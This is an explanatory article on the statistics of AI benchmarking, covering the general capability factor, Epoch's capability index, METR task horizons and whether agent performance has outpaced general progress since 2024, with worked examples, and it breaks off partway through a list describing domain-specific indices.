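# Have AI agent scores and task horizons grown faster than general capability since 2024?

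## What are the general factor, the agent residual and the task horizon?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. In many benchmarks, such as the graduate-level science test GPQA, the model answers each question once, as in a written exam. In an agent benchmark, the model takes many actions with tools to finish a task. It runs a command, reads the error message, edits a file and tries again. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model has to repair real faults in open-source software.

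A language model only produces text, so other software must run its commands, return the results, manage its memory and keep the loop going until the task ends. This software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, picks a scaffold for each model it tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, lists both research scaffolds such as ReAct and commercial products such as Claude Code among the options. An agent score therefore measures a model and scaffold together, and it can change with the scaffold even when the model stays the same.

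Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, but so has nearly everything else language models do. To tell whether agents have improved more than the models' general progress would predict, we need a measure of that general progress.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single hidden quantity, "general intelligence" or *g*, to explain this. Language models show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight benchmarks pair by pair and found that all 28 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which approximate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair was again positively correlated,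 with a mean of 0.79.

Correlations this strong make it possible to summarise a model's scores on many benchmarks with one number, and the general factor is the number that best accounts for them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. The corresponding figure for human test batteries is typically 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer. The share depends on which tests are included. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analyses a broader mix of benchmarks, from advanced mathematics to video and operating a desktop computer. In that analysis, the leading component captures only about half of the variance.

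People who sit an intelligence test are a sample from a population, whereas AI models arrive in order, each one an attempt to beat the last. Early models score badly across benchmarks and late models score well, which is part of the reason any two benchmarks correlate across the whole series. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories optimise for the benchmarks they know about. Computing power is another factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) finds that, within a family of models trained with the same recipe, the leading component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) above 0.9.

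Zhu estimated how much of the leading factor reflects timing by regressing every benchmark on release date and repeating the factor analysis on the residuals. The leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%, but the factor remained dominant. The adjustment also removes some genuine progress, because later models tend to be more capable.

None of this establishes that the general factor measures a single thing inside the models. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a cause, and only the regularity is secure here. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work to raise all of them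 at once because customers want them all. Agent scores that keep pulling ahead of other scores would be puzzling in a deep world, but expected in a contingent one whenever developers spend more on agents than on other things.

### One number per model

Standard factor analysis needs a full table, with every model scored on every benchmark. No such table exists over any long period, because researchers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the table.

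Their way round the gaps comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together, from who succeeded at what. It allows a comparison between two pupils who sat different exams, provided that enough other pupils link the exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's estimate of the general factor by this method. At its core is one formula:

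predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (the ECI itself), D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score rises with C, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. Epoch fits all the C's, D's and a's together, using only the scores and not release dates or training compute.

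The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
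| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A rise of ten index points therefore corresponds to 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. The slope is like a loading in factor analysis, which measures how strongly a benchmark responds to a given factor. In a model with several factors, a benchmark has a loading for each one. A one-factor model cannot represent differences such as the one *A benchmark is a sensor* describes for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test that responds strongly to skill at agentic coding and weakly to skill at mathematics.

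The index has an arbitrary scale. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling all of them while halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning by itself, and GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores can be compared, and according to Epoch AI's notes on the index, a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A rise of a given number of points a year cannot be interpreted in isolation, but a change in that rate shows progress speeding up or slowing down.

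Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number can capture a model's capabilities, though they acknowledge that this is "of course not the case". They then tested the assumption, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores their formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. That is good for so crude a model, but it leaves 19% unexplained.

### The agent residual

The residual is the gap between the score a model obtains and the score its general factor predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models scored above the prediction and several Claude models below it. They read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

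The agent residual is the part of a model's score on agent tasks that its general factor does not predict. It can be positive or negative. The natural unit for it is the logit, or log-odds, which for a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). In this unit Epoch's curve becomes a straight line, because the predicted log-odds are simply a(C − D). The residual is then

residual = ln(p/(1−p)) − a(C − D)

where p is the observed score.

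If a model's capability equals the difficulty of an agent benchmark, its predicted score is 50% and its predicted log-odds are 0. If it scores 62%, its observed log-odds are ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, so the residual is +0.49 logits. Dividing the residual by the slope, a, converts it to index points. The residual is worth 6.1 points if a = 0.08 and 2.3 points if a = 0.21. On this one benchmark, the model performs like a model that many points higher on the index. A gap of 6.1 points is almost a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

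Percentage points are easier to read than log-odds, but they mislead near 0% and 100%. A model that scores 97% against a prediction of 85% has also beaten its prediction by 12 points. Its residual in log-odds is 1.74, over three times as large, because it fails 3% of the time instead of the predicted 15%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so Epoch trims scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting the index.

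A residual on a single benchmark also contains noise from the test and from the estimate of C, so a sensible agent residual averages over several agent benchmarks. Epoch does something similar with its domain-specific indices, which re-estimate a model's capability from the benchmarks of one field. However, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these indices as evidence on long-run trends, because of the scaling that makes them comparable with the general index.

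### The task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, which is based on how long tasks take people. It used 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning research and related work. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours is to write a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies. A later version of the suite has 228 tasks.

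METR times professionals with about five years of experience as they attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When a task has too few successful attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have lengths based on such estimates.

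AI agents then try every task, typically six to eight times each, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. How long the agent takes is irrelevant. For each model METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation it is

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

The logarithm on the left is natural, so the left-hand side is the same log-odds as before. The log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles, and α sets their overall level. METR estimates α and β separately for each model and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the task horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

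As an invented example, let α be 4.14 and β be 0.6, with t in minutes. Then α/β is 6.9 and the 50% horizon is 2 to the power 6.9, or about two hours. The same curve gives a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. The chance reaches 80% at about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

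The formula also explains why people count horizons in doublings. Raising α by β doubles the horizon, whether it started at two minutes or two hours, so equal gains in ability add equal numbers of doublings but very different numbers of minutes. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and that of o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, which is nearly twelve doublings. They estimated one doubling every 207 days over the whole period. Plotted in minutes, everything before the last few models would look like a flat line. The doublings need not be equally hard to achieve, and Nguyen and Fithian find that those between 2 and 30 minutes are much easier.

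A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would need less time. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

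Epoch and METR both model the log-odds of success as a slope times the difference between ability and difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take humans. As a result, Epoch's index can include almost any benchmark, but its units have no intuitive meaning. METR's horizon is measured in hours and covers mostly software work.

The index and the logarithm of the horizon are both linear in ability, so index points can be converted to doublings of the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85. When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling. At that rate, a model 20 points above another should have a horizon four doublings longer, or 16 times as long. If its horizon is 32 times as long, the extra doubling beyond the general factor's prediction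 is also an agent residual, in different units.

### A large residual is not a growing one

One claim about agents is that some models are much better at agent tasks than their general capability predicts. A similar claim, which needs different evidence, is that agent performance at the frontier (among the most capable models of each date) has grown faster than general capability. The second claim is about the residual trend, which is how the agent residual changes over time, not its size in any one model.

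Suppose the best agents of 2024 and 2026 both scored 0.5 logits above their predictions. The residual is large, but its trend is zero because agent scores rose exactly as fast as the general factor implied. Now suppose the best agent scored 0.2 logits below its prediction in 2024 and 0.2 above in 2026. Both residuals are small, but agent scores rose faster than the general factor implied. Comparing models released in the same month can reveal a large residual, but measuring a trend requires models released over time.

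Epoch analysed its benchmark scores and found a small second component, of borderline statistical significance, that favours agent tasks. Claude models score highest on it. If Claude models have always had a positive agent residual, the residual at the frontier will jump when a Claude model takes the lead from another company's model, even if no company's own residual has changed. Anyone who claims a trend in the residual therefore has to check that it did not come from a change in which company leads.

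The residual trend is the observed yearly gain minus the gain predicted from the general index. For example, if the index of the leading models rises 15 points in a year and an agent benchmark has a slope of 0.1 logits per index point, the predicted gain is 1.5 logits. If the observed gain is 1.8 logits, the residual trend is +0.3 logits a year, equivalent to three index points a year on top of the 15.

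A positive trend could have at least three explanations. Scaffolds may have improved, so that the same model would finish more tasks now than in 2024. Developers may have increased agent-targeted training, mostly reinforcement learning in simulated environments with tools, which Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 could speed up horizon growth. Or there may be a separate ability to complete long tasks, which the general factor does not include and which has grown faster than it.

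## Do agent benchmarks measure anything beyond the general factor?

The agent residual is meaningful only if agent benchmarks share a second factor, so that models that beat their predicted score on one tend to do so on the others. If each benchmark measured only general capability plus some quirks of its own, a model might beat its predicted score on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, and fall short on SWE-bench Verified. Over enough agent benchmarks the quirks would cancel, leaving every model's agent residual close to zero and no trend to look for.

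Agent benchmarks probably share a small factor beyond the general one. Whether researchers find it depends on which benchmarks they include and what they assume about missing scores.

### How to tell a second factor from noise

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Even a table of random numbers has a second component, so one is meaningful only if it is larger than chance would produce.

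Researchers usually rely on parallel analysis to check whether a component is more than noise. They run the same analysis on random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in the random tables. A cruder test, the Kaiser rule, keeps a component only if it accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does.

Both tests tend to reject small factors when the general factor is large. Zhu applied both to twelve benchmarks, each scaled to a variance of 1, so the total variance was 12. The leading component accounted for 79.4% of that, or about 9.5, which left about 2.5 for the other eleven components. To pass the Kaiser rule, a second component would have needed more than 1, or about 40% of the remainder. A real agent factor could easily fall short of this, so an analysis that retains one factor rules out a large second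 factor but not a small one.

The number of factors also varies between studies. One study Zhu reviews found three factors in 27 tasks and 29 models, and another found eight in 44 benchmarks and 60 models. Zhu notes that the count depends as much on the rule for retaining factors as on the data.

The answer may also depend on what the general factor represents. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of openly available models is largely a proxy for size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific capabilities took its place. These predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than the older approach did. Kearns used text reasoning tasks, so the result doesn't apply directly to agents,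 but it shows how a dominant factor can hide narrower ones.

### The case for a single factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* retained only one factor in a parallel analysis, even though two of its benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks, and τ-Bench tests them on serving simulated customers while following a company's rules.

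The general factor explains 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores and 67% in τ-Bench scores. These shares are the squares of the benchmarks' loadings on the factor, 0.834 and 0.818. The factor explains more of the variance in GPQA scores (89%), about the same in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge (68%), and less in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (59%). On these figures, agent benchmarks are tied to general capability about as closely as some ordinary exams are.

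This is weaker evidence against an agent factor than it might seem. If only one factor existed, the correlation between two benchmarks would equal the product of their loadings, which is 0.68 for Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench. An agent factor would make their correlation higher than that. But the table has only two agent benchmarks, so all the evidence for such a factor would have to come from this one pair, and factor analysts generally want at least three tests for each factor.

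Zhu's study had a better chance of finding a separate agent factor because it used four work-related benchmarks instead of two, including Terminal-Bench, a banking version of τ-Bench, and GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu set the standard before looking at the results. After an adjustment for release date, parallel analysis had to retain a factor on which all four benchmarks had loadings of at least 0.40, higher than their loadings on any other factor. No factor met this standard. The test used only the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some of these are the same model at different reasoning settings.

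Correlations between benchmarks suggest the same thing. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. According to its summary, which covers 15 benchmarks, the median correlation is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. So benchmarks in the same category agree only a little more than benchmarks in different categories.

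These correlations are better evidence about subject areas than about agents, because none of Epoch's four categories is for agent tasks. They also depend on how many years of models each benchmark covers. METR's task horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), whereas Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, which makes weak correlations with other benchmarks more likely. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

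The general factor seems to have weakened as developers changed their methods. Krakauer split models by release date and repeated the analysis on four question-answering, mathematics and coding benchmarks. The leading component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% from April to September 2024, and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer interprets the new second factor as a contrast between depth of search and breadth of recall. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and none of the four benchmarks involves agents.

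### A second component that looks like Claude

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found the small second component that favours agent tasks by analysing the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had several reasoning settings, he took its best score on each benchmark. He converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds. Principal component analysis needs a complete table, so he filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models.

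The leading component, which is the general factor, had positive weights on all the benchmarks that mattered to it, from 0.30 for GPQA down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were small enough to be noise. The second had these weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
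| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

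The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square is that benchmark's share of the component. The four agent benchmarks make up 54%, the two vision benchmarks 20% and FrontierMath Tier 4 about 7%.

This is good evidence that agent benchmarks have something in common, since four of them fall on the same side of the component. But the component is a contrast and not a clean measure of agent skill, because a model can also score higher on it by doing worse on other benchmarks. A model that is one unit above average on all four agent benchmarks and average on everything else scores 1.47 (0.42 + 0.37 + 0.35 + 0.33). A model with average agent scores that is one unit below average on video, pictures and advanced mathematics scores 0.89, which is 60% as much.

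SWE-bench Verified, probably the best-known agent benchmark of the period, has a weight of 0.23 on the general component but is not among the seven main weights on the borderline component. Whatever the borderline component measures, it has more to do with using computers and running simulated businesses than with fixing code.

Burnham first interpreted the component as skill at agent tasks combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. A colleague said it simply distinguished Claude models from others. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and thinks Anthropic makes its models this way on purpose.

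The component separates models by developer far more clearly than by release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 ranks first, ahead of Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, and GPT-5, the newest of the ten models, is at the opposite end. Agents may still have made special progress in those years, because the method makes this component uncorrelated with the general one, which rises steadily with release date. Any agent gains that accompanied general progress were therefore counted in the general component.

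The method for filling in missing scores is another reason for caution. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, filling its gaps with their scores makes the Claude family look more uniform than it is, which would strengthen the component. Using scores from other companies' models, if those were the most similar, would weaken it. Either effect could be decisive because the component only just passes the test.

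### Do the differences between developers hold up?

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with newer models and a different method. The researchers gave each of fifteen models from eight families seven scores from tests outside any agent environment, covering abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. They then used records of each model working on banking tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench, to grade seven operations, including planning, choosing the next action and recovering from errors. Each operation earned 1 for complete success, 0.5 for partial success and 0 for failure.

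Next they predicted the operation grades from the test scores. For each family of models, they fitted the prediction on the other families only, so that a model's close relatives could not inform its prediction. The test scores had some predictive power for all seven operations, as expected if there is a general factor. But the Claude models tended to do better than predicted, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. These gaps were consistent across different subsets of the tasks, so a few odd tasks are unlikely to have caused them.

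The contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 is striking.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests outside the agent environment** | | |
| Knowledge | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| Meeting format and content requirements | 77.1 | 68.2 |
| **Operations during banking tasks** | | |
| Planning | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Choosing the next action | 39.7 | 58.4 |
| Recovering from errors | 40.7 | 58.3 |
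| Deciding when to stop | 31.8 | 48.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on all seven tests, including the four that the table leaves out, but lower on all seven operations. A single general factor can't explain this pattern, because the model with the higher factor should be ahead on both the tests and the operations.

All of this evidence, however, comes from one kind of task, customer service at a bank. That work rewards careful attention to rules and confirmations, and a model could be good at it without being good at, say, long programming projects. Burnham's analysis suggests that the Claude advantage extends more widely, but it covered older Claude models and different rivals. OpenAI models had mixed results in Guo and colleagues' study but were at the bottom in Burnham's.

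### How much does a second dimension help prediction?

One way to measure how much a second dimension matters is to hide a benchmark's scores and predict them from scores on other benchmarks. If one number per model predicts agent scores as well as several numbers do, the extra numbers add little.

Researchers disagree about how well non-agent benchmarks predict agent scores. *APTBench* (2025) compared results on general and agent benchmarks and concluded that general benchmarks predict agent scores poorly. A few models did well on every kind of agent benchmark, which suggested a universal "agentic ability". *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should predict agent scores because they already measure the planning, coding and checking that software repair requires. It reports that a small selection of non-agent questions does predict overall agent scores.

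Two features of *APTBench* help reconcile these results. It took the general scores from base models, meaning models before the training that turns them into assistants, and the agent scores from the finished versions, so any differences in that later training made the general scores less predictive. Many of the models also had nearly the same general scores, which limited how much those scores could predict. General capability explains most of the variation in agent scores when models range from weak to strong, but differences among models of similar strength mostly reflect other factors.

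Zhu measured that remaining part by hiding each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, once with a single factor and once with three. Three factors predicted better. With ridge regression, the best-performing method, they reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). That is roughly 4% of the variance in scores, since each benchmark has a variance of about 1. Two, four or five factors also predicted better than one.

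In Zhu's two tests on the same data, the work-related benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, but three factors predicted them better than one did. This improvement is hard to attribute to agent skill in particular, because three factors also predicted the eight academic and other benchmarks better. When Zhu hid a work-related benchmark, the predictions for it could still use the other three, and he did not run the harder test of hiding all four together. When he replaced ridge regression with methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well, the single factor predicted better.

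### An agent axis by design

In August 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended Epoch's index from one ability per model to four, which it inferred from the data. The lab also wanted to place people on the same scales as AI models. A single number cannot do this, because most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, whereas many models do the reverse.

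The expected score of a model on a benchmark is, in the standard form of such a model,

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)))

The four C's are the model's abilities, and the four a's are the benchmark's loadings on them, all positive. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score a model would get by guessing, which is 0.25 for questions with four options. If the weighted sum of abilities equals D, the expected score is halfway between g and 1. With a single ability and no guessing, this becomes the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, except that D is in log-odds instead of index points.

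The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This assumption is questionable for agent tasks, because a model that cannot use a terminal will not complete a terminal task even if it knows a lot of chemistry. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most and on the others least:

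- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2, and VPCT.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath, and tests of hazardous knowledge in chemistry and biology.
- **Agentic capabilities:** GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro, in all of which a model works through long tasks.
- **Legacy question answering:** older tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA, which few people run on new models.

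An agent axis that emerged from the scores without anyone labeling the agent benchmarks would be better evidence for a second dimension than Burnham's borderline component, but the axis did not emerge unaided. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, a far smaller share than in the table behind Epoch's index. The average test-taker has about six scores, from which the method must estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation reached different solutions.

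The lab therefore added assumptions, as is normal in Bayesian statistics, which combines prior beliefs with data to give a range of plausible values for each quantity. It strictly required a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as any of its members. It also assumed, less strictly, that each new release in a model family improves on the previous one, and by more if more time has passed.

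The runs agreed on one set of axes only when the lab imposed both assumptions. They split between two different sets with neither assumption, and still split with the ordering of people alone. A version with three axes split in two even with both assumptions. The agent axis therefore depends on both the scores and the assumptions. It is also weak evidence of how fast agents have improved, because the expectation of steady improvement builds in some of the growth.

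The lab used a logarithmic measure of accuracy to test how well the model predicted scores not used to fit it. The four-axis model beat a one-axis model by about 1,000 points (±33). The assumptions added about 107 points (±18).

The four-axis model's 1,000-point lead over the single-axis model is overwhelming, but a single axis was bound to fail on this table even without agent benchmarks. The table includes both people and AI models, and some of its puzzles are easy for people and hard for models. The comparison therefore shows that people and models differ in more than one way. It does not show how much of the gain came from the agent axis, and the lab had no stable three-axis model to compare with the four-axis one.

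Even the final version had two solutions, one reached by six of its ten runs and the other by four. Both have the same axes and fit the scores equally well, but they place the human groups differently, especially on the agent axis. On average, the minority solution places these groups 2.71 units lower on the agent axis, 1.58 units higher on legacy question answering, and in almost the same position on scientific knowledge. The two solutions also place 18 AI models differently, all on the agent axis. These are small models from 2023 and 2024 and older ones from 2022 and 2023. The frontier models have the same positions in both solutions.

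## Why can a standard index hide a difference in growth rates?

The gain that the general index predicts for an agent benchmark depends on the benchmark's slope, which Epoch estimates from the same scores that a researcher would then compare with the prediction. If agent scores have climbed steeply all along, the fit gives agent benchmarks steep slopes, so the predicted gain matches the observed one and the residual trend is zero.

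### How a steady difference disappears

In an invented example, the frontier's true question-answering and agent abilities both start at 130. Question-answering ability rises 10 points a year and agent ability rises 15. Every benchmark has a true slope of 0.1. We track one question-answering benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and one agent benchmark with a difficulty of 145.

| Year | Question-answering ability | Question-answering score | Agent ability | Agent score |
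|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 27% | 130 | 18% |
| 1 | 140 | 50% | 145 | 50% |
| 2 | 150 | 73% | 160 | 82% |

Now fit a one-factor model and anchor its single capability, C, on question answering, so that C is 130, 140 and 150 in the three years. Agent ability, A, is a straight-line function of C:

A = 130 + 1.5(C − 130) = 1.5C − 65

Put this into the log-odds of success on the agent benchmark:

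0.1(A − 145) = 0.1(1.5C − 210) = 0.15(C − 140)

The right-hand side has the form of a one-factor model with a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 140, and it reproduces the agent scores of 18%, 50% and 82% exactly. The agent residual is therefore zero in every year and has no trend, even though agent ability grew 50% faster than question-answering ability.

Suppose agent capability A and general capability C are related by A = kC + m. A benchmark with slope a and difficulty D then has log-odds of a(A − D), which equals ak(C − (D − m)/k). A model that uses only C therefore fits the benchmark exactly, with slope ak and difficulty (D − m)/k, and leaves no residual to show that A grew k times as fast as C.

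The slope alone can't reveal the difference in growth rates, because real slopes vary by more than the gap between 0.1 and 0.15. ARC-AGI's is more than twice as steep as WeirdML's, and neither is an agent benchmark in the sense that OSWorld or SWE-bench Verified is. A benchmark's slope also depends on how widely its tasks range in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and the slope is steep. A slope of 0.15 could therefore reflect fast growth or tasks of similar difficulty.

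Epoch's fitting procedure doesn't discourage the steeper slope either. Epoch AI says it assumes that slopes vary around a typical value and estimates the amount of variation from the data. Its starting guess for that variation implies that about two-thirds of slopes lie between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one, which includes a slope of 1.5 times.

High correlations between benchmarks don't rule out a difference in growth rates either. The rank correlations in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measure only how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of models. In the invented example, the two benchmarks order the models identically, so the rank correlation is 1, but the growth rates differ by half.

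A sceptic could argue that the index hides nothing, because the two descriptions predict the same scores and differ only in their units. This objection has some merit. Saying that agent ability rose 15 points and question answering rose 10 is meaningful only if a point is the same size on both scales. The example ensures this by assuming equal slopes, but we can't assume that for real benchmarks. Claiming that agents improved faster therefore requires a unit from outside the scores. Without one, the scores support only the weaker claim that agent progress sped up or slowed down relative to general progress.

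### What happens when growth changes speed

The weaker claim is testable because a straight line can't fit a change in slope. Suppose question-answering ability rises 10 points a year for four years, while agent ability rises 10 points a year for the first two years and 20 points a year for the next two. On an agent benchmark with a true slope of 0.1, the log-odds then rise by 1 logit a year for two years and by 2 logits a year after that. The table shows the least-squares line, with C again anchored on question answering.

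| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, relative to year 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fitted line | −0.4 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Residual | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The line rises 1.5 logits a year, again a slope of 0.15 per index point. The residual falls by 0.5 logits a year in the first half and rises by 0.5 logits a year in the second. Its trend therefore changes by 1 logit a year, which exactly matches the actual increase in agent growth of 10 points a year.

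However, the residuals show the wrong trend within each half. They make agents appear to fall behind question answering in the first two years, when agents actually kept pace. Other histories would also produce the same residuals. If agent ability had risen 5 points a year and then 15, agents would have improved more slowly than question answering for the first two years, but every residual in the table would be the same and the fitted slope would be 0.10. If it had risen 15 points a year and then 25, agents would have improved faster throughout, but the residuals would again be the same, with a slope of 0.20.

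Epoch's actual fit would distribute the bend differently, because it estimates C from all the benchmarks together. If many of them were agent benchmarks, the estimated C would grow faster after the second year. The agent residuals would then shrink, and the question-answering residuals would bend the other way.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the general index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Each figure compares a series with its own past, so the arbitrary units cancel out. Doubling the size of every index point would halve the points gained each year both before and after the change, leaving the percentage the same. The two percentages can therefore be compared, unlike index points a year and doublings a year. Taken at face value, the index sped up more than the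 horizon did, but the changes came six months apart and the two series do not cover the same models.

### Domain-specific indices have the same problem

Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, but none specifically for agent tasks. The software engineering index is probably the nearest substitute, but because of how Epoch builds these indices, plotting it against the general index can't show which is rising faster.

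1. Epoch fits the general index to all its benchmarks and keeps the difficulty and slope that this gives each benchmark.
2. It selects the benchmarks that belong to one field. A model needs scores on at least two of them.
3. It holds the difficulties and slopes fixed and finds a new capability value for each model, the one that brings the predicted scores in that field closest to the observed scores. Closeness here means the smallest sum of squared errors, with a slight penalty on extreme values.
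4. It reports the results on a scale comparable to the general index.

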